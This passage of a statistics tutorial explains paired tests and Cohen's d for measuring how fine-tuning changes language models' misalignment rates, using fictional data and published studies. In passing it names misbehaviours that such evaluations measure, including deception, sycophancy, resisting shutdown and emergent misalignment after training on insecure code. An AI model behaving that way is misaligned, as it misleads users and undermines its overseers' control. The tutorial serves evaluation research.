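2. Find the noncentrality parameter for which only 2.5% of studies would give a t of 5.74 or more. It is about 2.43.
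3. Find the one for which only 2.5% would give a t of 5.74 or less. It is about 8.95.
4. Divide both by √10. The 95% interval for d_z runs from 0.77 to 2.83.

The R package MBESS has a function for this search. *Mean Differences* gives an approximation that needs only a calculator, d_z ± 1.96 × √(1/n + d_z²/(2n)). Here the approximation gives 0.81 to 2.83, close to the interval from the noncentral t method, which is exact if the differences are normally distributed.

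The interval for d_z is wide even though the p-value is 0.0003. Its upper limit is 3.7 times its lower limit, compared with 2.3 times for the interval in percentage points (3.3 to 7.7), because chance variation in both the mean and s_D affects d_z.

No exact interval is known for d_av. A common approximation, by Algina and Keselman, multiplies the limits for d_z by s_D and divides them by the pooled standard deviation, which gives 0.10 to 0.35 in the example. Cousineau and Goulet-Pelletier tested eight methods in 250 simulated scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. Algina and Keselman's 95% intervals contained the true value at least 94.4% of the time. Intervals from a method that Cousineau and Goulet-Pelletier had proposed in 2018 contained it as little as 87.5% of the time with ten pairs, and they no longer recommend that method for confidence intervals. Two of their new methods reached 95% in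 every scenario, and their paper includes R code for both. The scenarios only went up to a correlation of 0.9, so they do not cover data like the example, where the correlation is 0.992.

*Mean Differences* has a simpler formula for the standard error of d_av, which gives an interval of 0.15 to 0.30 for the same data. This interval is too narrow for ten questions because the formula treats the standard deviations as known.

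It is easy to report the value of one version of d with the confidence interval for another. Lakens works through an example in which ten people rate two films, and reports a d_z of 1.50 with an interval from 0.42 to 1.80. That interval is for d_av, which is 1.13 in his data. The noncentral t distribution gives an interval from 0.56 to 2.40 for d_z.

### More completions make d_z larger

Proponents of standardised effect sizes point out that they do not depend on the sample size, whereas t does, as *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* notes in summarising their arguments. This holds for the number of questions. It fails for the number of completions per question, because random variation in the answers is part of s_D. In the terms of the earlier formula for noise,

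d_z = mean shift / √(data variance + prediction variance / K)

Suppose fine-tuning raises the true misalignment rate by 5 points on average, and the rise varies between questions with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the rates are near 20%, one completion has a variance of about 1,600, so the prediction variance for a pair is about 3,200. The table also gives d_av, assuming each model's true rates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points.

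| Completions per question (K) | Standard deviation of D | d_z | d_av |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 13.6 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 6.4 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 2,000 | 5.2 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Two laboratories could test the same pair of models on the same questions, one with 20 completions per question and the other with 200. On average they would find the same 5-point rise, but the first would report a d_z of about 0.37 and the second about 0.78. By Cohen's labels, the first effect would be small and the second nearly large, only because the second laboratory sampled more completions per question.

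d_av also rises with K, but it levels off sooner here, since the spread between questions makes up more of its denominator. *Cohen's d_z makes me dizzy when considering measurement error* (2023), a blog post on meta-analysis, derives the general result. Noise shrinks both versions, but the amount by which it shrinks d_z depends on the correlation between the true scores as well as on the number of trials. Which version is better for combining studies depends on what they have in common. If d_av without noise is similar across studies, differences in procedure scatter the observed d_z values much more than the observed d_av values. If it is the noise-free d_z that is similar, the observed d_z values scatter less. Researchers rarely know which of these holds for a set of fine-tuning studies.

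In *Rethinking Cohen’s d*, Brandmaier (2026) proposes that the d stand for "detectability", or how noticeable an effect is given the precision of the measurement. That description fits d_z well. He also shows how to adjust d for unreliable measurement. For d_z, the adjustment subtracts the prediction variance, divided by K, from the variance of the differences. With 20 completions in the scenario above, the remaining variance is 185 − 160 = 25, which restores the noise-free d_z of 1.00.

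With few questions, such an adjustment is unreliable because it subtracts one uncertain number from another of similar size. It is impossible in the ten-question example because the prediction variance divided by 100 is 38 and the variance of the D column is only 9.17, so the result would be negative. With the more realistic standard deviation of 6.2 points, d_z would be 0.89 instead of 1.82.

### A published case: the Bioalignment study

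*Bioalignment* (Northen and Wang, 2026) used a before-and-after design like the one in this example and reported both a paired t and a Cohen's d. It tested whether language models favour synthetic technology over solutions from biology, and whether fine-tuning could shift that preference. Each of the 50 prompts describes an engineering problem and lists three biological and three synthetic sources of ideas. For lightweight materials, the list includes the structure of a mantis shrimp's club and a library of synthetic polymers. The model estimates the probability that each source will lead to something better than the best existing solution. The score is the mean probability for the biological sources minus the mean for the synthetic ones, so a positive difference from the base model to the fine-tuned one is the change the researchers wanted.

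They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, on papers about biological problem-solving. Their formula for d divides by the pooled standard deviation of the scores, which makes it d_av. The last three rows of the table are recalculations from the published figures.

| | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | −0.141 | −0.111 |
| Fine-tuned score | −0.009 | −0.057 |
| Mean difference | 0.132 | 0.054 |
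| Reported t, 49 degrees of freedom | 4.23 | 2.89 |
| Reported d | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| d_z (t / √50) | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| d with the base model's standard deviation | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| Implied correlation r | −0.06 | −0.01 |

Northen and Wang call the effect large for Llama and medium for Qwen. With d_z, the same labels would be medium and small.

The ratio of the two versions of d gives the correlation, r. For Llama, (0.87 / 0.60)² is about 2.1, and setting this equal to 2(1 − r) gives an r just below zero. This assumes equal standard deviations before and after fine-tuning, which is not quite true here. The base models' standard deviations were 0.112 and 0.069, and the reported values of d imply about 0.18 and 0.11 after fine-tuning, but allowing for this difference hardly changes r.

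Pairing therefore gained almost nothing. Unpaired tests would have given t values of about 4.35 and 2.90, compared with the reported 4.23 and 2.89. A correlation near zero also means that a prompt's score before fine-tuning did not help predict its score afterwards. Random variation in the answers could cause this, or fine-tuning could have changed which prompts drew the most synthetic-leaning estimates. A null comparison would help distinguish these explanations, because random variation would lower the correlation between its runs too.

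A paired test with 49 degrees of freedom needs 50 complete pairs, but the unmodified Qwen model gave a usable answer to only 47 of the 50 prompts (94%). With 47 pairs, the test would have 46 degrees of freedom, and a t of 2.89 would correspond to a d_z of 0.42 instead of 0.41. The discrepancy matters little for the effect size, but it leaves the number of pairs in the test unclear.

When fine-tuning changes the spread of the scores, as it seems to have done here, Lakens suggests dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of the base model's scores. This version, often called Glass's Δ, is larger than the other two for both models because the base scores varied less than the fine-tuned ones.

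The intervals are too wide to support any of the labels. By Algina and Keselman's method, the 95% interval for d_av runs from about 0.43 to 1.30 for Llama and from 0.17 to 0.99 for Qwen. Qwen's "medium" effect could therefore be anywhere from below the cutoff for "small" to above the cutoff for "large".

### "Small", "medium" and "large"

Cohen wrote that the labels are relative to the discipline, the context and the research method, according to *Benchmarks*, a chapter of the same guide as *Mean Differences*. Lakens calls the values arbitrary and would use them only for findings so new that there is nothing to compare them with. He notes that a small effect can matter, giving the example of an intervention that reliably reduces suicides with a d of 0.1.

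Cohen wrote for the behavioural sciences, where the standard deviation usually describes how much people differ. When d_av compares two models, the standard deviation describes how much scores differ between questions, so it depends on which questions the researcher chooses. If the researcher in the ten-question example had left out the two mildest and the two most provocative questions, the mean rise would still be 5.5 points, but the pooled standard deviation would fall from 24.3 to 15.0 and d_av would rise from 0.23 to 0.37. Adding a wide range of questions to make an evaluation more representative therefore makes the effect look smaller, even if the mean rise stays the same.

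Cohen's d can also be very small when a rare behaviour becomes much more common. If fine-tuning raises the rate of misaligned answers from 0.1% to 0.6%, Westfall's preferred d, based on single completions, is about 0.08, which is below the threshold for a small effect. But the rate is six times as high, and a million conversations with one answer each would contain 5,000 more misaligned answers. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the answers contain and who receives them, neither of which affects d.

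The labels do have the advantage of being fixed before anyone saw the data. A researcher who decides what counts as a large change only after seeing the result can call almost anything large. Setting a threshold in percentage points before running the evaluation gives the same protection, and the threshold can reflect the harm at stake.

### The case for percentage points

The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* recommends reporting effects in their original units when people have an intuitive sense of them. Its example is that children grow about 6 centimetres a year between the age of two and puberty, which means more to most readers than a number of standard deviations. Misalignment scores are already in such units, since a rise of 5.5 points means 5 or 6 more misaligned answers in every 100.

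Vanhove (2015) argues in *More on why I don't like standardised effect sizes* that standardising can also hinder the comparisons between studies that it is supposed to make possible. In the Bioalignment results, Llama's score moved 2.4 times as far as Qwen's, but its reported d is only 1.5 times as large, because Llama's scores also varied more from prompt to prompt. Someone comparing only the values of d would underestimate how much further Llama moved.

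A difference in percentage points also doesn't show the base model's score. A rise of 5.5 points from 0% means that a behaviour has appeared for the first time, while the same rise from 40% means that an already unreliable model got somewhat worse. A report therefore needs both models' scores as well as the difference and its interval.

Other changes measured on the same scale, such as the shifts caused by a benign fine-tune or a second training run, are a better guide to size than Cohen's labels. Kaplan's two runs on the same harmful data differed by about 5 points for Llama, so a gap of that size between two fine-tuned versions of that model would be unremarkable. In Northen and Wang's paper, the scores of ten unmodified models spanned 0.37 from the most synthetic-leaning to the most biology-leaning, so Llama's shift of 0.132 is over a third of that range. After the first 200 training steps,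 Llama's score fluctuated with a standard deviation of 0.036. Qwen's whole shift of 0.054 is only one and a half times that, although the fluctuation comes from a different model.

Westfall thinks standardised effect sizes are generally a bad way to summarise data, but accepts them for calculating power. They can also help when two evaluations have no common unit, for example when one judge rates harmfulness from 1 to 5 and another from 0 to 100. But the two values of d are comparable only if they use the same type of standard deviation, a similar mix of questions and a similar number of completions per question.

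## When the tests and the effect size disagree

On the original ten questions, the rise was significant under both the paired t-test (p = 0.0003) and the Wilcoxon test (p = 0.002). Changing one score is enough to make the two tests disagree. The first three cases below use fictional data, and the fourth comes from a published benchmark.

### One extreme question

Suppose the fine-tuned model scores 84% on question 1 instead of 14%. The base model still scores 4%, so the difference is 80 points instead of 10. The scores on the other nine questions stay the same.

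| | Original data | Question 1 rises by 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 3.03 | 23.86 |
| t | 5.74 | 1.66 |
| Paired t-test, p | 0.0003 | 0.13 |
| 95% interval from the t-test | 3.3 to 7.7 | −4.6 to 29.6 |
| Wilcoxon test, p | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Sign-flip test, p | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Hodges-Lehmann estimate | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 95% interval from the Wilcoxon test | 3 to 8 | 3 to 41 |
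| d_z | 1.82 | 0.52 |
| d_av | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The model got worse on all ten questions, and far worse on one, but the t-test no longer gives a significant result. This is because the standard deviation of the differences rose almost eightfold, while their mean only a little more than doubled. The Wilcoxon p-value stays the same because a difference of 80 gets rank 10, just as the difference of 10 did.

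Cohen's d_z falls because its denominator, the standard deviation of the differences, grew. Cohen's d_av rises in proportion to the mean difference, because the fine-tuned scores happen to have the same standard deviation with 84 in the list as with 14. The correlation between the two models' scores drops from 0.992 to 0.52, which is close to the value at which the two versions of Cohen's d are equal.

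Derrick, Broad and colleagues (2017) study this effect in *The Impact of an Extreme Observation in a Paired Samples Design* by changing one difference and leaving the rest alone. Past a certain point, increasing that difference in the direction of the overall effect raises the p-value, which they call the extreme observation paradox. In the ten-question example, t peaks at 6.2 when question 1 rises by about 6 points. It falls to 3.8 for a rise of 20 points, and the result stops being significant at a rise of 44. A rise of 96 points, the most possible from a base score of 4%, gives a t of 1.54.

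The t statistic is usable here, but the t distribution is the wrong thing to compare it with. The sign-flip test uses the raw differences, including the full 80 points, and still gives a p-value of 0.002, because only two of the 1,024 patterns of signs, all positive and all negative, give a t as far from zero as 1.66. The t distribution puts the probability of such a t at 13%. It also requires a t of at least 2.26 for significance at the 5% level, which no pattern of signs can reach with these differences.

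A p-value of 0.002 is good evidence that fine-tuning changed the model, but it doesn't measure the mean change across similar questions. That mean depends on how common questions like the first are. Ten questions are too few to distinguish a share of 1% from one of 30%, so both intervals in the table are wide.

A trimmed mean also limits the influence of one question, and Derrick and colleagues include a trimmed t-test, Yuen's test, in their comparison. In its simplest form, the test drops the two largest and two smallest differences, which gives a mean of 5.5 points and a p-value of about 0.005. But those figures would be the same if question 1 had risen by 10 points, so they describe the typical question and leave out the worst one.

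Real differences can be lopsided too, though usually less than this. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives harmlessness scores from 0 to 100 for a coding model before and after training on insecure code, using eight questions in three formats each. The score fell on all 24 prompts, by an average of 6.8 points, but five prompts account for about 60% of the total fall. Averaging over the formats leaves eight differences, from 1.1 to 15.0 points. The t-test on these gives a p-value of about 0.005 and the Wilcoxon test 0.008, so the unevenness isn't severe enough to matter here.

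In the fictional case, the report should say that nine questions rose by 1 to 9 points and one, question 1, rose by 80. Dropping question 1 would raise t to 5.48, much as dropping the extreme patient raised it in Student's sleep data, but the researcher should keep the question in the results and read its completions. If the labels are right, the researcher should then write more questions like it to find out how far the problem extends.

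### Five questions that all got worse

The second case has only five questions, with differences of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points. The mean is 6 points and the standard deviation is 1.58, so t is 8.49, the p-value is about 0.001 and d_z is 3.8. The Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests both give a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five differences.

The two nonparametric tests use only the fact that all five questions moved in the same direction, which would happen one time in 16 if nothing had changed. The t-test also uses how close together the five differences are, compared with their distance from zero. Five differences drawn from a normal curve centred on zero would very rarely land so close together and so far from zero.

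That extra evidence depends on the assumption of normality. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score by 4 to 8 points on half of all possible questions and lowers it by 4 to 8 points on the other half, so that the true mean change is zero. The scores on five randomly chosen questions would still all change in the same direction one time in 16, and t would then usually be above 8 or below −8. The t distribution gives a result that extreme a probability of about 0.1%, but it would occur in about 6% of such studies.

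Skewed differences can also raise the t-test's false positive rate. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, simulated studies in which the true mean difference was zero. With five observations, the t-test gave a false positive in 7% of studies when the skewness was 1 and in 13.6% when it was 3. The Wilcoxon test gave none because it can't reach significance with five observations.

de Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, takes a more favourable view, finding no objection in principle to a t-test on as few as two observations. The paper considers a paired test workable at such sizes if the paired scores are highly correlated, which a model's scores before and after fine-tuning often are. A high correlation helps the test detect a real change. It doesn't make the differences normal, and the paper itself ends with a caution about the credibility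 of findings from small samples.

Checking the spread is more useful here than arguing about normality. When both models give misaligned answers about 20% of the time, random variation in 100 completions from each gives D a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Five differences would have a standard deviation at or below the observed 1.58 only about 1% of the time. A value this small inflates both t and d_z. If we use 5.7 instead, the standard error is 2.5 points and the mean is 2.4 standard errors from zero. That is still evidence of a change on these five questions, but it is far weaker than a t of 8.49 suggests.

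The Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0625 doesn't contradict the t-test. All five scores rose by a similar amount, and five questions are too few to show more than that without an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Many small improvements and two severe failures

The third case has 20 questions and 200 completions per question from each model, so scores move in steps of half a point. Fine-tuning raises the scores on 18 questions by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 9 points, and lowers the scores on the other two by 90 and 95 points.

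| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | +4.98 points |
| Median difference | −4.25 points |
| Hodges-Lehmann estimate | −4.25 points |
| Paired t-test | t = 0.74, p = 0.47 |
| Sign-flip test | p = 0.50 |
| Wilcoxon test | W+ = 39, p = 0.01 |
| d_z | 0.17 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | −0.63 |

The mean and the median have opposite signs. A researcher who ran only the Wilcoxon test would report a significant fall in misalignment, and one who ran only the t-test would report no significant change. Neither would report that the model now fails almost completely on two questions.

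The Wilcoxon test gives a different result from the t-test because it uses ranks instead of points. The two failures get ranks 19 and 20, which add up to 39, while the 18 improvements get ranks 1 to 18, which add up to 171. In points, the failures add up to 185 and the improvements to only 85.5. This time the sign-flip test agrees with the t-test. The mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one if and only if the two large differences have the same sign. That happens in half of the sign assignments, so the p-value is exactly one half.

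Adding questions wouldn't bring the two tests' results closer. If a larger set had the same proportions, the Wilcoxon evidence for an improvement would get stronger, while the t-test would need about 140 questions to detect the rise in the mean.

The sign test would be even more misleading, with a p-value of 0.0004 in favour of an improvement. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applies this test to training runs instead of questions, testing whether the share of runs in which each training method lowered misalignment differs from one half. Two methods lowered misalignment in 19 of 20 runs on models with emergent misalignment, which gives a p-value of 0.00004. This is strong evidence that these methods usually help, but the test doesn't measure how much worse the twentieth run was.

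The two failures matter most when deciding whether to release the model. Suppose users sent 1,000 questions, spread evenly over these 20. The 18 improvements would prevent about 43 misaligned answers, and the two failures would add about 93. This calculation treats all misaligned answers as equally bad. If the misaligned answers were rude replies on the 18 improved questions but instructions for self-harm on the other two, the average would understate the damage.

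The two failures are almost certainly real. A rise from 2% to 92% means 184 misaligned answers out of 200 instead of 4, a difference that random sampling could not plausibly produce. It is less clear how common such questions are. Two out of 20 is 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 3% to 30%. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes the general problem of scale, which is that developers test a model on thousands of examples and users then send it far more. A failure on two evaluation questions could therefore affect many conversations after release.

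The report should therefore give the full wording of the two questions, both models' scores on them and some typical answers. Readers can then judge how serious the failures are, and other researchers can test similar questions to see which ones also produce the failure. If the wording shows that both questions concern the same subject, fine-tuning has damaged one particular behaviour, and an average over 20 unrelated questions is a poor way to measure that damage.

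Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found this kind of masking in real fine-tuned models. Models with nearly the same misalignment rate on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues differed widely in which behaviours had changed. Their benchmark, EMERGE, therefore gives separate results for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, with about 400 test items for each. Separate averages help when a whole behaviour changes, but they can still hide individual failures. If two items out of 400 rose by 90 points, the average would rise by only 0.45 points.

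### Mean shift or typical shift

The third case depends on which kind of change the researcher wants to measure. Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about this choice for decades. They compare two search systems on the same set of topics, much as a fine-tuning study compares two models on the same questions. *Inference at Scale Significance Testing for Large Search and Recommendation Experiments* (2023) describes two opposite recommendations. One group took the result of the randomization test, which for paired data amounts to flipping the signs of the differences, as correct. It advised against the Wilcoxon and sign tests because they often disagreed with that result. Another group ran simulations and recommended both tests.

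Urbano sides with the first group and wants the field to stop using the Wilcoxon test. A review of 25 statistics textbooks found that many recommend it whenever data are not normal, but only about half mention that it assumes symmetry. Urbano measured skewness in 53,703 pairs of search systems from past competitions, and about a quarter had a skewness above 1 in absolute value. The table shows how often each test gave a significant result in simulations with a skewness of 1 and a true mean difference of zero.

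| Observations | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.0% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 45.2% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 100% |

With more data, the t-test improves but the Wilcoxon test gets worse. Urbano counts every significant result here as an error because the question is whether the two systems have the same mean. His criticism of the Wilcoxon test is right for questions about means, and it applies equally to anyone who uses a Wilcoxon p-value to show that a model's average misalignment rate rose.

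If a fine-tuning study tests only whether the model changed at all, these results are not errors, because skewed differences with a mean of zero still reflect a real change. Urbano's explanation of why earlier simulations favoured the Wilcoxon test fits this distinction. Those simulations generated both systems' scores from the same model, so the differences were symmetric and the test's error rate was correct.

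"Typical" also needs a definition, because the Wilcoxon test can be significant even when the median difference is zero. *Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation* compares satisfaction ratings from patients and their physicians. The median difference was zero on every item, so the two ratings matched in a typical consultation. The Wilcoxon test was still significant on every item, even after correction for multiple comparisons, because most of the ratings that differed did so in the same direction. The mean differences on the first six items were between 0.34 and 0.46.

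A company deciding whether to release a model needs the mean shift. A researcher studying whether narrow training shifts a model's general disposition has more reason to use the typical shift, since a change confined to two questions isn't a general one. Neither is enough for studying rare, severe failures, which also requires looking at the largest individual differences. Choosing between the mean and the typical shift after seeing which one is significant would defeat the purpose of the test.

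### Significant but negligible

In the fourth case, both tests detect a change, but it is too small to matter. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) faced this problem on a large scale in *Alignment Forecasting*, which studies whether an AI system can read a training dataset and predict, before any training, whether the dataset will make a model misaligned. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset increases a given misbehaviour. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, deception and resisting shutdown. To score the forecasts, they needed a rule for deciding when an increase had really occurred.

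Chen and colleagues measured each misbehaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer and three acceptable ones. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its score was the share of its answers that were misaligned. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and GPT-5.4 removed any that were ambiguous, malformed or unrealistic. The researchers then had three leading models answer each remaining question ten times, and rejected it if any of the three chose the misaligned answer more than 20% of the time. The untrained models therefore had low scores, typically around 3%, and scored zero on most of the easier questions.

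#### Why they chose a one-sided Wilcoxon test

Chen and colleagues give three reasons for their choice of test. The scores are bounded and heavily skewed, so they considered the t-test's assumption of normality a poor fit. Pairing removes the differences in difficulty between questions. They used a one-sided test because they wanted to detect only increases. For an increase, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one, so their threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a two-sided threshold of 0.10.

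The reasons for pairing and for a one-sided test are sound, but skewed scores alone don't justify the Wilcoxon test, because the t-test's assumption is about the differences between paired scores, not the scores themselves. By the rule of Boos and Hughes-Oliver, 200 questions are enough for a t-interval if the skewness of the differences is no more than about 2.5. Differences that are mostly zero with a few large values could be more skewed than that, so the Wilcoxon test may still have been reasonable.

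Chen and colleagues also write that the test follows a procedure that Betley and colleagues used to identify emergent misalignment. That attribution is unconfirmed, so the reasons for using the test should not depend on it.

#### How half a point becomes significant

Chen and colleagues note that with 200 questions, an increase of about 0.005, or half a percentage point, can be statistically significant. That is 20 more misaligned answers out of 4,000. Suppose 50 questions each get one more misaligned answer than before, 30 get one fewer and the other 120 stay the same. The mean difference is 0.5 percentage points, and the one-sided Wilcoxon p-value is about 0.02. The t-test gives about 0.01, so the increase is significant under either test. But d_z is 0.16, below Cohen's threshold for a small effect. Chen and colleagues describe shifts of this size as too small to matter for behaviour.

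#### A floor based on harmless training

They therefore added a second condition. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and also larger than the changes that harmless training produces in the same model. To measure those, they trained each model on six sets of correct factual answers, about education, health, geography, law, astronomy and music theory. For each model and type of misbehaviour, the minimum increase is

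floor = mean benign shift + K × standard deviation of the benign shifts

Suppose the six harmless runs change a model's sycophancy score by 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.0, 0.3 and −0.2 points. Their mean is 0.10 and their standard deviation is 0.24. If K is 3, the floor is 0.81 points, so an increase of half a point doesn't count even if it is statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues chose K separately for each model by cross-validation. They divided the six harmless datasets into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways, calculated the floor from one group and counted how often the other group exceeded it. They chose the smallest K that kept this false-positive rate at or below 5% on average. In a further check that kept some data out of the choice of K, they estimated the actual rate at 0.76%.

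Six runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the shifts are normally distributed, the true value could be from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. Cross-validation corrects for this on average across all 16 types of misbehaviour, but the floor for any one type may be much too high or too low.

A change can also exceed the floor and still be too small to matter. If a model hardly changes under harmless training, its floor is close to zero and a tiny increase can pass. Among the increases that met both conditions after training on data other than the harmless sets, 15% were smaller than 1 point. These increases were significant and unusual for the model, but they may still be unimportant. A fixed minimum in percentage points would exclude them.

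*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses such a fixed threshold. It evaluates a model during training with 72 open-ended questions and calls it dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned. That figure is between the 1.4% that the paper attributes to noise in the base model and the roughly 8% at which misaligned behaviour becomes noticeable. This threshold has the opposite weakness. It applies only to the level after training, so a model that goes from 0% to 5% passes, although that would be a large change.

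#### Testing the rule

Chen and colleagues checked whether the small increases affected their main result. Their best forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801, meaning it gave a real increase a higher probability than a case without one about 80% of the time. The table shows what happened to the 426 test cases when the researchers added a fixed minimum or left out small increases.

| Rule | Cases | Increases | AUROC |
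|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 426 | 95 | 0.801 |
| Increase must also exceed 1 point | 426 | 90 | 0.792 |
| Increase must also exceed 2 points | 426 | 81 | 0.828 |
| Leave out increases below 1 point | 422 | 91 | 0.799 |
| Leave out increases below 2 points | 413 | 82 | 0.832 |

The forecaster did slightly better with a 2-point minimum, which suggests that the smallest increases were close to noise. The conclusion about forecasting holds under every version, although the strictest one excludes 14 of the 95 increases.

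They also found that one of the six harmless datasets, on health, was among the datasets used to test the forecaster. Recalculating the floors without it changed 8 of the 426 labels and left the AUROC almost the same.

Chen and colleagues also checked how the number of answers per question affected the labels. For the 417 cases with question-level data, they simulated new answers from the observed rates and reapplied the rule, 400 times. With 20 answers per question, 2.2% of the labels changed. With 80, 0.5% did, and the four least certain small increases never changed. This supports the labels less than it seems to, because the simulation treats the observed rates as the true ones, so adding simulated answers will always move the labels toward the original result. The simulation shows how noisy 20 answers per question are, but only new answers from the models could confirm a small increase.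 It also keeps the questions and training runs fixed.

Chen and colleagues also apply the half-point standard to their own results. They used the forecasts to remove harmful examples from a real training dataset, which lowered average misalignment by 1.13, 0.26, 0.11 and 0.04 points on four models. They point out that only the first reduction is well above half a point.

#### What the rule would miss

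According to the instructions to the forecasters, the significance test is meant to stop a few outlying questions from determining the average. This suits a study of broad misalignment, but the test can exclude rare, severe failures. In the third case above, the mean rises by 5 points, ten times the half-point shift, but the one-sided p-value for an increase is about 0.99, so the result would not count as an increase under the rule, whatever the floor.

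The same can happen with 200 questions. Suppose scores on five of them rise by 80 points, scores on another 95 change slightly in random directions, and the rest stay the same. The mean rises by about 2 points. The five large changes raise W+ by only 0.84 standard deviations, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.2. A developer who used this rule to screen models before release would need a separate check for large changes on individual questions.

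### From disagreement to next check

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests significant, t-test not; all or nearly all differences have the same sign | One extreme difference has inflated the standard deviation | Read that question's completions, check the labels and write similar questions |
| t-test significant, Wilcoxon test not; five or fewer non-zero differences | The Wilcoxon test cannot reach 0.05 | Compare the spread of the differences with the noise expected from the completions, and add questions |
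| Wilcoxon test significant, but the mean has the opposite sign | Many small changes one way and a few large ones the other | Name the questions with large changes and state whether the mean or the typical shift matters |
| Wilcoxon test significant, but the median difference is zero | Many unchanged questions, with most of the others moving the same way | Report the number of zeros and the mean difference |
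| Both tests significant, but the mean difference is a fraction of a point | Enough questions to detect a trivial change | Compare the change with benign fine-tunes and with a minimum in percentage points |
| d_z large, d_av small | A consistent change that is small next to the spread between questions | Judge the size from both models' scores and the difference in percentage points |

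## Choosing the test and the number of questions in advance

A researcher who picks a test after seeing the scores can pick the one that gives the result they want. Knowing how well each test detects a real change helps them choose beforehand. On symmetric data, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test differ less in this respect than people often assume.

### Relative efficiency

Statisticians compare two tests by their relative efficiency, the ratio of the numbers of observations they need for the same power. If the Wilcoxon test has an efficiency of 0.955 relative to the t-test, it needs about 105 questions to match the t-test on 100. For large samples and symmetric differences,

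relative efficiency = 12 σ² (∫ f(x)² dx)²

where f is the probability density of the differences and σ is their standard deviation. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proved in 1956 that this can never fall below 0.864, whatever the shape of the distribution. It has no upper limit.

| Distribution of the differences | Relative efficiency | Questions the Wilcoxon test needs to match a t-test on 100 |
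|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.864 | 116 |
| Normal | 0.955 | 105 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 100 |
| Normal, but 5% of questions have three times the spread | 1.20 | 84 |
| Laplace (a sharp peak and heavy tails) | 1.50 | 67 |

Choosing the Wilcoxon test therefore sacrifices little power at worst and sometimes gains a lot. It is more powerful than the t-test even when only 5% of the questions are unusually variable. Blair and Higgins reached a similar conclusion in 1985 by simulating paired data with various distributions. They found that the Wilcoxon test was often much more powerful than the t-test and never much less powerful, and they recommended it for typical use.

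The formula assumes that fine-tuning shifts a symmetric distribution of differences up or down without changing its shape. If scores fall sharply on a few questions and rise slightly on the rest, the two tests measure different changes, so comparing their power makes little sense.

The formula also ignores that, with few questions, the exact Wilcoxon test has only a limited set of possible p-values, so its real false-positive rate is usually below 5%. The rate is 3.9% with eight or nine questions and 4.9% with ten, so adding the tenth question helps more than the extra data alone would.

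### Simulations with evaluation scores

Arawjo ran the most relevant recent comparison, using simulated evaluations with up to 100 questions. The simulations covered right-or-wrong answers, ratings from 1 to 5, and continuous scores between 0 and 1. The continuous scores most resemble misalignment percentages, and they had 14 different distributions, including one with 70% zeros. Arawjo combined each distribution with seven levels of similarity between the paired scores and with a true effect of zero, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations, then simulated 300 studies for each combination.

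The table shows how often each test gave a significant result when there was no effect (false positives) and when there was one (power), averaged over all settings. The permutation test here is the sign-flip test.

| Test | Continuous: false positives | Continuous: power | Ratings: false positives | Ratings: power | Right or wrong: false positives | Right or wrong: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
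| Paired t-test | 4.9% | 54.2% | 4.7% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 36.9% |
| Wilcoxon | 4.8% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 47.2% | 2.7% | 35.4% |
| Permutation | 4.8% | 54.1% | 2.7% | 43.2% | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| Sign test | 3.2% | 43.9% | 2.5% | 40.8% | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 6.6% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 51.5% | 2.9% | 37.0% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 4.0% | 52.0% | 3.9% | 47.1% | 2.0% | 34.2% |

On continuous scores, the first three tests have nearly the same power. The ordinary bootstrap seems more powerful only because it gives too many significant results, whether or not there is a real difference. With 20 questions, its false positive rate is 7.0%. The sign test has much less power because it ignores the size of the differences.

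In the figures for right-or-wrong answers, the Wilcoxon test has seven points more power than the sign test, even though an exact Wilcoxon test on such data is the same as the sign test. This is probably because the Wilcoxon p-values came from the normal approximation. Arawjo calls the result odd and recommends a version of McNemar's test for such answers instead.

For continuous scores, Arawjo also reports that the highest false-positive rate in any single setting was 9.7% for both the t-test and the Wilcoxon test. With 300 studies per setting and nearly 100 settings at each sample size, chance alone would produce a maximum of about that size.

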